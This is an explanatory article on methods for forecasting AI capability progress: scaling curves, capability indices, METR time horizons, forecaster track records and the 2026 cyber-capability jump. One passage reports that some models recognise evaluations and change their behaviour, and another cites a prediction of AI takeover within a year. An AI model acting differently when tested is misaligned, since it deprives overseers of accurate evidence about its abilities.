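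Each forecaster's score measures how much it improved on the simplest prediction, that the curve would stay at its last observed value. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means a perfect forecast. On the smooth loss curves of ordinary training and fine-tuning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66, so its typical error was about a third of the simple forecast's. The best conventional curve-fitting method scored 0.62 without using any information about the experiment.

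The gap was larger for reinforcement learning, where the curve shows a noisy reward. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43, and the best curve-fitting method scored 0.13. About a third of that lead came from the description and the code. On 211 runs that members of the public uploaded, often with sparse records, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.31 and the same curve-fitting method scored 0.07.

The language models add some knowledge of what a change in training does. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a change to the code that took effect only after the part of the curve the forecasters could see. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Picking whichever run was ahead at the time of the forecast was right in 46% of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by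 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116. This was one simple change, and there is no evidence that a model could do the same for an unfamiliar kind of data.

Adding the complete curves of three related runs to the prompt cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error in predicting loss curves by 39%, while letting the models run code and search the literature made little difference. Runs that were going to fail were the hardest to predict. When Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, no practical monitor caught even half of the failures in advance.

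These forecasts could save a developer a lot of compute by showing which runs to stop. But they predict only the loss or reward for the rest of a run that has already started. The developer would need a different forecast for a model's score on a test of some other ability, or for the abilities of a model ten times as large.

### When every present model scores at chance

Most of these methods fail when no current model does better than guessing on a task. If every score is 25%, a flat line fits the data as well as one that rises sharply just after the last point. OpenAI's forecast left out problems that its small models never solved. Scores from a hundred public models don't help if all of them are guessing, because a forecaster can't use those scores to learn how performance on the task depends on the models' other abilities. The probability of the correct answer may still be rising, but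 as the invented four-option question shows, the score won't necessarily rise too.

One method deals with this case directly. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, fine-tuned existing models on examples of the task. After fine-tuning, weaker models began to beat guessing than could do so with only a few examples in the prompt, and the more examples Snell and colleagues used for fine-tuning, the weaker these models could be. They described a model's score by

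score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

Here B is the score from guessing and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. A is how fast it rises after that. They then fitted a formula for how E moves with the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + c

They predict when a model without fine-tuning will start to succeed by setting D to the small number of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt.

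They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of public models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Using only saved copies of the smallest model, which were all at or near the level of guessing, they predicted the loss at which the larger ones would begin to improve. On all four tasks the prediction was within 0.1 of the true value. By leaving out the later copies, they also measured how early they could have made a successful prediction:

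| Task | Compute needed for the ability, relative to the best model used in the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

This lead is short, since developers can increase compute by more than that from one model to the next. Snell and colleagues contrast it with the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI achieved for tasks its small models could already do. The standard for success was also loose compared with the lead. By Kaplan and colleagues' rule, lowering a loss of 1.8 by 0.1 takes about three times the compute, so a prediction could count as correct and still misjudge the compute by as much as the whole lead. Many of the predictions were closer than that.

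Snell and colleagues chose four tasks on which they knew larger models succeed. Their experiments therefore test whether the method correctly predicts when an ability appears, but not how often it would predict an ability that never appears.

APPS is a set of difficult programming problems. The LLaMA 2 models, which have up to 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of them. The method predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would start to make progress at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. There is no LLaMA 2 model of that size to check the prediction against.

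The method requires a few hundred or more examples of the task with correct answers, and fine-tuning on them must lift at least some current models above chance. If every fine-tuned model still scores at chance, the forecaster has nothing to extrapolate from and cannot tell whether the ability will appear in the next model or ten models later. Snell and colleagues think the method may work less well for agents, whose tasks can require many different skills at once.

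## How do forecasters allow for jumps they cannot foresee?

Forecasters can still predict overall progress when they have nothing to extrapolate on a particular task. An insurer can similarly estimate how many houses in a city will burn down next year without knowing which ones. This works because fires are numerous and mostly unconnected, but the estimate fails if wind spreads one fire through a whole district.

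Suppose progress on an overall measure comes in equal jumps that arrive independently and at random. If an average year brings n jumps, the standard deviation of a year's progress is 1/√n of the average, which is 10% for 100 jumps a year and 50% for four. Michaud and colleagues' theory that learning consists of many small gains suggests that AI is closer to the 100-jump case. But a new training method can improve hundreds of abilities at once, and then the gains are not independent and no longer average out.

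### Many tests on one scale

A single benchmark can only distinguish between models within a narrow range of ability, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, tries to solve this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistics behind it. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

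score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula gives them scores of 31% and 79%.

Ho and colleagues estimated the difficulties from the models' scores rather than setting them by hand. Suppose models A and B have scores on an easy test, and models B and C have scores on a hard one. B's two scores show how much harder the second test is, so the researchers can compare A with C without a test in common. They estimated all the values together, choosing those that best matched 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For the published index, Epoch AI scales the values up so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

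This calculation doesn't use release dates, yet the capability of the best models rose along a nearly straight line over time, by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A forecaster can extend the line without knowing which skills will make up the next 0.55 units, if she assumes that developers will keep adding skills at about the same rate.

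Ho and colleagues tested this assumption at a deliberately difficult point by extending the trend from the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The forecast for the following year was slightly too low. Every model that set a new record in that period was a reasoning model, so one change of method had raised many scores together. The small size of the error is still encouraging, because the forecast used no information about reasoning models.

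The meaning of a point on the index is less clear. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps like a thermometer's. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that other things people care about need not rise in proportion. Like the average of 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' study, the index can follow its trend exactly while one dangerous ability jumps.

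### Measuring ability in hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to picture. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. Such a curve has the form

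chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's original set of tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew only its horizon couldn't have predicted which tasks would fall into each group.

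Ordinary work is messier than METR's tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and which a program can score. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares horizons estimated from the ECI with company data on real research tasks from late 2026. He estimates that the tasks AI could complete with 80% success were about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. The ECI-based estimates were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A forecast of METR's horizon is therefore a forecast of performance on a certain kind of test, and performance on a company's own research may improve at a different rate.

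### Which years to count

METR fits an exponential trend, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals, because it matches the data much better than a straight line does. The doubling time depends on which models go into the fit. METR (2026) published three values in January, when it introduced a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. For a model with a horizon of 12 hours, they imply very different horizons a year later, since

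horizon after a year = 12 hours × 2^(365 / doubling time in days)

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 44 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 83 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 206 hours |

The forecast is about one 40-hour working week using the trend over the longest period, and five using the trend over the shortest. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives forecasts of 58 to 128 hours. The forecasts from the other two periods both fall outside that range, so the usual margin of error doesn't cover the difference between them.

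A long trend has more data, but it may mix an old pace of progress with a new one. Forecasters who use a shorter trend can pick up a recent change, but they have to assume it will last. If developers have been gaining from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, for example, progress could slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their compute. A forecaster who chooses 89 days is assuming that the faster pace since 2024 will continue, even if her method looks like simple extrapolation.

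The forecast also depends on which tasks are used. On METR's earlier set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, which would give a horizon of 56 hours instead of 83. The new tasks made the trend steeper by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the seven models in its sample that METR had measured on both sets. A doubling of the horizon on the old set corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, though seven models are too few for a precise figure.

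Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his sample came from METR's time horizon programme. Several forecasts that appear to confirm one another may therefore depend on the same tasks. He had both a METR horizon and an estimate of training compute for only seven of his 62 models, too few to establish how much of the trend comes from compute.

Long horizons are also hard to measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added much longer tasks and put the best models' horizons at about a working week, with a doubling time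 of roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 120 hours in a year.

### Leaving room for a break

A margin of error around a trend covers ordinary variation in the pace of progress, but it may not cover a jump as large as the one that came with reasoning models. A forecaster can give such a jump its own probability. In the following illustration, she expects an index to gain 15 points in a year, with a standard deviation of 3, and allows for a jump that would add another 10 points.

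| Chance of a break | Median gain | 95th percentile | Chance of gaining over 22 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.0 | 19.9 | 1% |
| 5% | 15.2 | 22.1 | 5% |
| 10% | 15.4 | 25.0 | 9% |
| 20% | 16.0 | 27.0 | 18% |

A 10% chance of a break hardly changes the median forecast, but it raises the 95th percentile by about five points and makes a gain of over 22 points about nine times as likely. Two forecasters can therefore publish almost the same median and still disagree strongly about whether to prepare for a jump. Readers can see this disagreement only if both forecasters also publish the upper end of their range.

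The 10% is hard to choose. The chance of seeing no break in five years is 59% if the true chance of a break is 10% a year, and 90% if it is 2%. Five years without a break would therefore do little to show which figure was right. Forecasters also have to guess the size of the break.

A forecaster could instead try to notice a break soon after it starts. Ho and colleagues simulated data in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled, and with moderate noise their method detected the change within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. If a real acceleration occurred in one period out of ten and the method never missed one, about 77% of its alarms would still be false.

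On the real data, the method detected a change in April 2024, when the rate of progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. It rose by a factor of 1.95, just below the factor of 2 that Ho and colleagues required for an alarm.

### Asking people

Forecasters can also ask many people for their probabilities. Expert panels consist of researchers and other specialists. Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on questions about world events. Platforms such as Metaculus let anyone make forecasts and update them until the question closes, then score the forecasts against the outcome.

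Forecasts depend heavily on the question asked. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The second question's stricter test added about four years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues' report on a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, found a much larger gap. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but did not give them a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation until 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should have been much closer.

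A conditional question is also easy to misread. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as an AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if they did. Someone who holds both views gives AGI by 2050 only a 40% chance, half of 80%.

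Combining forecasters' answers can hide a possible jump. If nine people give a capability a 2% chance of appearing next year and a tenth person gives it 80%, the median is 2% and the mean is almost 10%. Using the median limits the effect of one person's mistake, but it also discards that person's warning if they know something the others don't.

Every question needs a rule for deciding the answer, so the organisers have to think of a capability before they can ask about it. They can partly avoid this by asking about the trend itself, for example whether any model will exceed the ECI's trend line by 10 points within a year. Forecasters could then bet on a break from the trend without saying what would cause it.

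### Modelling the causes of progress

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts progress by simulating its causes. In its model, AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, so progress can accelerate without a separate break in the trend. Because the researchers don't know the correct values for many of the quantities involved, they run the model many times with different values and report the range of results.

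One milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The first version of the model used METR's time horizon to estimate when it would arrive, but nobody knows how long a horizon such a system needs. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the required horizon from three years of human work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He assumed that the horizon doubles every four months, so this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

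Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to estimate the date. One uses AI revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies. In a simple version, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a constant rate, so that

months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

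Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. These estimates put the Automated Coder about 21 months later, in May 2028. The date isn't very sensitive to the uplift required, since raising that figure from 20 to 32 adds less than four months.

The current uplift matters more, and there is little agreement about it. In one study, METR measured 1.04 to 1.2, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In a survey, Anthropic's employees estimated 4 on average, which may well be too high. A current uplift of 1.2 would put the Automated Coder's arrival almost a year later than in Kokotajlo's estimate, and an uplift of 4 would put it about eight months earlier.

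All three methods gave similar dates, which Eli Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. However, the methods all extend recent growth, so something that interrupted or accelerated that growth could make them all wrong. The three researchers' overall forecasts differed widely even though they used the same model. Assuming that companies go as fast as they technically can, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave an 80% chance to the range from June 2027 to October 2070.

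After an investigation inside Anthropic, METR reported in November 2026 that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from these estimates that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three.

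The researchers then discarded the simulations that didn't match the new figure. In the remaining ones, the median date for an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later. Discarding simulations is a reasonable way to update, but it keeps the model's other assumptions, which may be the wrong ones. If 4% of simulations remain, the new forecast depends entirely on settings that the researchers had considered unlikely.

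The 1.7 is uncertain too. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the acceleration, but Naam cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

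Researchers have long disagreed about how far to trust trends. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the disagreement to 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected a gradual AI revolution, like the agricultural and industrial ones. In 2021, Yudkowsky argued about the same question with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. MIRI (2021), the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published the exchange.

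Christiano expects continuous progress because many people are trying to build useful AI. Before anyone builds a system that transforms the economy, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one that already has a large effect. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He called this a slow takeoff, although it means that AI affects the world sooner, through the weaker systems.

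Yudkowsky thinks people often find the smooth curve only afterwards, when they know which quantity to plot. He cited EfficientZero, a program that had reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames, as evidence against Christiano's view. They also disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated a Go champion in 2016. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. Few people had invested much in Go programs, so a company that made a serious effort could expect to improve on them quickly.

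Christiano's argument is strongest where many well-funded developers compete on something they already measure. It is weaker for an ability that nobody is trying to build or test. The small networks that learned parity partly support both men, since the networks' hidden progress was steady but their scores jumped.

Christiano's view is easier to test because a trend gives specific numbers for specific dates. People who expect breaks that no trend reveals can say little about when they will come. Their view is therefore less useful for planning, but it could still be true.

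Forecasters who trust trends can still expect fast progress, because a continuous curve can become very steep. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, said that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause in development.

AI Impacts, a research group, looked for jumps in the history of other technologies. For measures such as the size of ships and the power of explosives, its researchers extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years of progress each new record represented. Ten jumps clearly exceeded a century of progress at the earlier rate, and another 53 were smaller or less certain. The ten included the *Great Eastern*, a huge steamship of 1858, and the first atomic bombs.

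On average, a trend had one of these very large jumps about once in a thousand years. The researchers looked for trends they suspected had jumped, so the rate for technologies in general may be even lower. But 0.1% would be the wrong figure to use in place of the 10% in the illustration above, because an extra 10 points on an index that gains 15 a year is only eight months of progress. AI Impacts didn't count jumps of less than ten years' progress, so its study doesn't measure how often ones this small occur.

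### Testing instead of predicting

A developer can rely less on forecasts if it tests its models often and takes precautions when the results are unclear. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

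By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a fourfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 7%. Even so, assessing models once per fourfold increase may not be often enough. On three of four tasks, Snell and colleagues' method gave warning less than a fourfold increase in compute ahead, so the warning signs and the ability could both appear between two assessments.

Precaution makes sense because the two possible mistakes have different costs. If safeguards cost c, and releasing a dangerous model without them would cause harm h, a developer that wants to minimise the expected cost should use them whenever

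probability that the model is dangerous > c / h

If the safeguards work and the harm they would prevent is 50 times their cost, a probability of harm above 2% is enough to justify them. The developer doesn't have to think the model is likely to be dangerous.

*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, describes how several companies acted on this kind of reasoning in 2025. Although it had not proved that the models were dangerous, OpenAI released GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with additional safeguards because it could not rule out that they would help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also without such proof, added protections to new models because of the models' knowledge of dangerous weapons.

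OpenAI applied the same principle to computer attacks in 2026. In August, Reuters reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had reached Critical. According to Axios, it said that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber capabilities.

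A classification helps only if it changes what the company does. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and, Semafor reported, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new version relies more on regular risk reports and includes a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold, judging by her colleagues' report and the wording of the policy.

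Tests can also miss an ability that a model already has. Bengio and colleagues note that some models can recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. A low score from such a model is weak evidence that it lacks the ability, and testing more often won't fix this.

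## How often have capability jumps surprised forecasters?

Nobody can score a forecast unless the forecaster wrote down a number and a date before the result came in. In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a contest that collected such forecasts for four benchmarks. Forecasters gave probabilities for the best score that any AI system would reach by 30 June 2022, and by the same date in each of the next three years. Hypermind, the platform that ran the contest, paid them for accuracy. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first year's forecasts with the results:

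| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (actions in short videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (pictures altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The results for MATH and MMLU were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. When the contest opened, the best MATH score was 6.9%, and Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025. He had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the MATH score for 2026, and they gave only about a 25% chance that it would be above 50.3%.

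Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be, which may explain part of the miss. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that wider limits would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. The record MATH score came from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematical text, so a new kind of training data was part of the cause. Google published Minerva on the day the forecasts closed, and the forecasts would have looked much more accurate if the deadline had been one day earlier.

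One reader of Steinhardt's post argued that the forecasters should have allowed for a much wider range from the start. Researchers had tried only a few models on MATH, and scores on a new benchmark can rise very quickly once people work on it. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

A year later there was no such surprise. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt scored the forecasts he had made in July 2022 for June 2023. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result was at the 66th, so he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU.

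### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel underestimated progress, as forecasters had on MATH. It forecast a best score of 14% for 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of competitive programming tasks, but a model scored 33%. The comparison is rough because the benchmark's problems change over time, so the two figures may not refer to the same set.

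Ajeya Cotra's forecast of METR's time horizon shows how much can depend on the choice of trend. In January 2026, the best model METR had measured, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours because progress might have sped up, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. As she reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, soon reached about 12 hours.

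That measurement was very noisy. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The low end would mean no progress since Opus 4.5, and the high end would mean the model had already passed Cotra's 80th percentile.

Faisal reports that by November the best models' horizon was about a working week on METR's newer and longer tasks. If a week means 40 hours and the two sets of tasks are comparable, the result is close to Cotra's 80th percentile, which is high but not astonishing. A five-hour horizon that doubles every four months reaches 40 hours after a year, so a forecaster could have got the year about right by extending the faster recent trend, without predicting a break from that trend at any particular model.

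### The cyber jump of 2026

The clearest recent surprise came in computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length, again in human working time, of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The length grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

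AISI never offered either trend as a prediction, so strictly speaking no forecast failed. But a government that had planned around them would have been surprised, even after the usual checks. When AISI tested the February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Nobody knows how large the break was, because the tests were not hard enough to measure it. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so AISI can say that the time horizon is long, but not how long, or whether the two models began a faster trend.

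AISI also runs simulated attacks on small networks that have no active defenders. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one of them in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts it completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. A forecaster who counted only new model releases would have missed this change, because it came from an updated version of an existing model.

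In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.6 could find flaws in software but almost never managed to write an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to attack. In one experiment with known flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. They say Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits, and they attribute the ability to general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy". A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

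The jump was much smaller on the easier parts of the work. Carlini and colleagues also had models try to crash programs at about 7,000 points and graded the crashes on a five-level severity scale. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, a little over twice as many as Opus 4.6. It caused ten at the highest level, where Opus 4.6 caused none. A forecaster who tracked only the two lowest levels would have seen good but unremarkable progress.

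We would expect this if the new ability came from combining skills. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, were most concerned that the model could join partial results into complete attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) likewise found continued improvement on single challenges and significant improvement on multi-step attacks. A moderate gain on each step can make a whole attack much more likely to succeed, as in Barak's tasks with many steps.

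Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's statement that it didn't train for the ability, and even if the statement is true, other training could have strongly encouraged it. Practice at finding and fixing bugs builds many of the skills needed to exploit them. Someone who had seen the training plan might therefore have guessed that cyber ability would improve, but would still have had trouble predicting when models would start to complete whole attacks.

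Over the same months, general capabilities kept improving at nearly the same rate. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 a score of 150 on its Capabilities Index in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year compared with a trend of 14 or 15. Zvi Mowshowitz, who believes that progress has accelerated, grants that someone who looked only at public models could see steady progress apart from a jump at Mythos. A forecaster could have predicted the index almost perfectly through 2026 without foreseeing that models would soon become much better at breaking into computers.

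### A better model or a better test setup?

Some apparent jumps come partly from the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. On 3 September, the foundation reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

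The two scores came from different harnesses, the programs that show the model the state of the game, carry out its moves and manage what it can remember. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats models from every company alike. The higher score came from a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing a long history of moves. Both scores date from the same day, so the 37-point difference cannot be progress over time.

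A chart showing a rise from 0.5% in March to 99.9% in September would therefore overstate how much the model improved. The like-for-like rise, to 62.7%, is still very large for six months. Someone would have to run the March models in the new harness to find out how much it would have helped them. Better memory would have been little use if they could not work out the rules at all. But if they mainly lost track of what they had already tried, they may have had some of the ability in March despite their low scores.

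AISI faces a similar choice in its cyber tests. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare old models with new ones, although recent models gain the most from a higher limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Forecasters need to say which setup they mean, because a forecast can be right about scores under a fixed limit while people who use more tokens get far better results from the same models.

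### Faster since 2024, but why?

Surprises become more likely when the trend speeds up. Ho and colleagues' method had detected an acceleration beginning in April 2024, and Epoch AI later estimated from data up to December 2025 that the best score on its index grew about 90% faster after that month than before. An obvious explanation is reinforcement learning, which companies expanded greatly around then. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, a few months after the estimated change. The estimated date could easily be off by that much, so the timing neither confirms nor rules out this explanation.

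In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought a very large expansion of RL might raise METR's 50% time horizon to eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two. He estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Progress was faster, but several serious efforts to scale up RL had not produced a very large jump.

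Others expected the effect of RL to fade. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizeable share of compute spending. By November 2026, this had not happened on METR's tasks, where the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, but the prediction also covers 2027.

AI systems that help with research are another possible cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to them. The size of the acceleration, 1.9 times the earlier rate, surprised many forecasters. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone sped up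 progress by 1.7 times, well above that range. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5 had already given a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, so its readers had less reason to be surprised.

The 1.9 acceleration is measured against a baseline, and METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae notes. If Anthropic's normal rate was 20% higher than the one METR used, the same progress would count as an acceleration of 1.6. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with the frontier, which would help explain how the company's index could rise much faster than before while the best public score stayed close to its trend.

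Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the speed-up came partly from more research effort, much of it by AI, and partly from progress becoming easier, for example through RL. Nobody has published a comparison that separates the two causes, which would require a company to repeat a year of its research without one of them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that several prominent forecasters brought their dates forward after METR's heavily redacted report, while a sceptic objected that the report "is missing too much".

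### Jumps that did not come on time

Greenblatt's forecast of eight hours is one of several that were too high. *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of fast progress, also overestimated progress in its first months. In August 2025, readers compared it with GPT-5 in a LessWrong thread, *tdko's Shortform* (2025). The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real programs, would reach 85% by the end of that month. The actual figure was about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out, so models had made roughly half the predicted gain.

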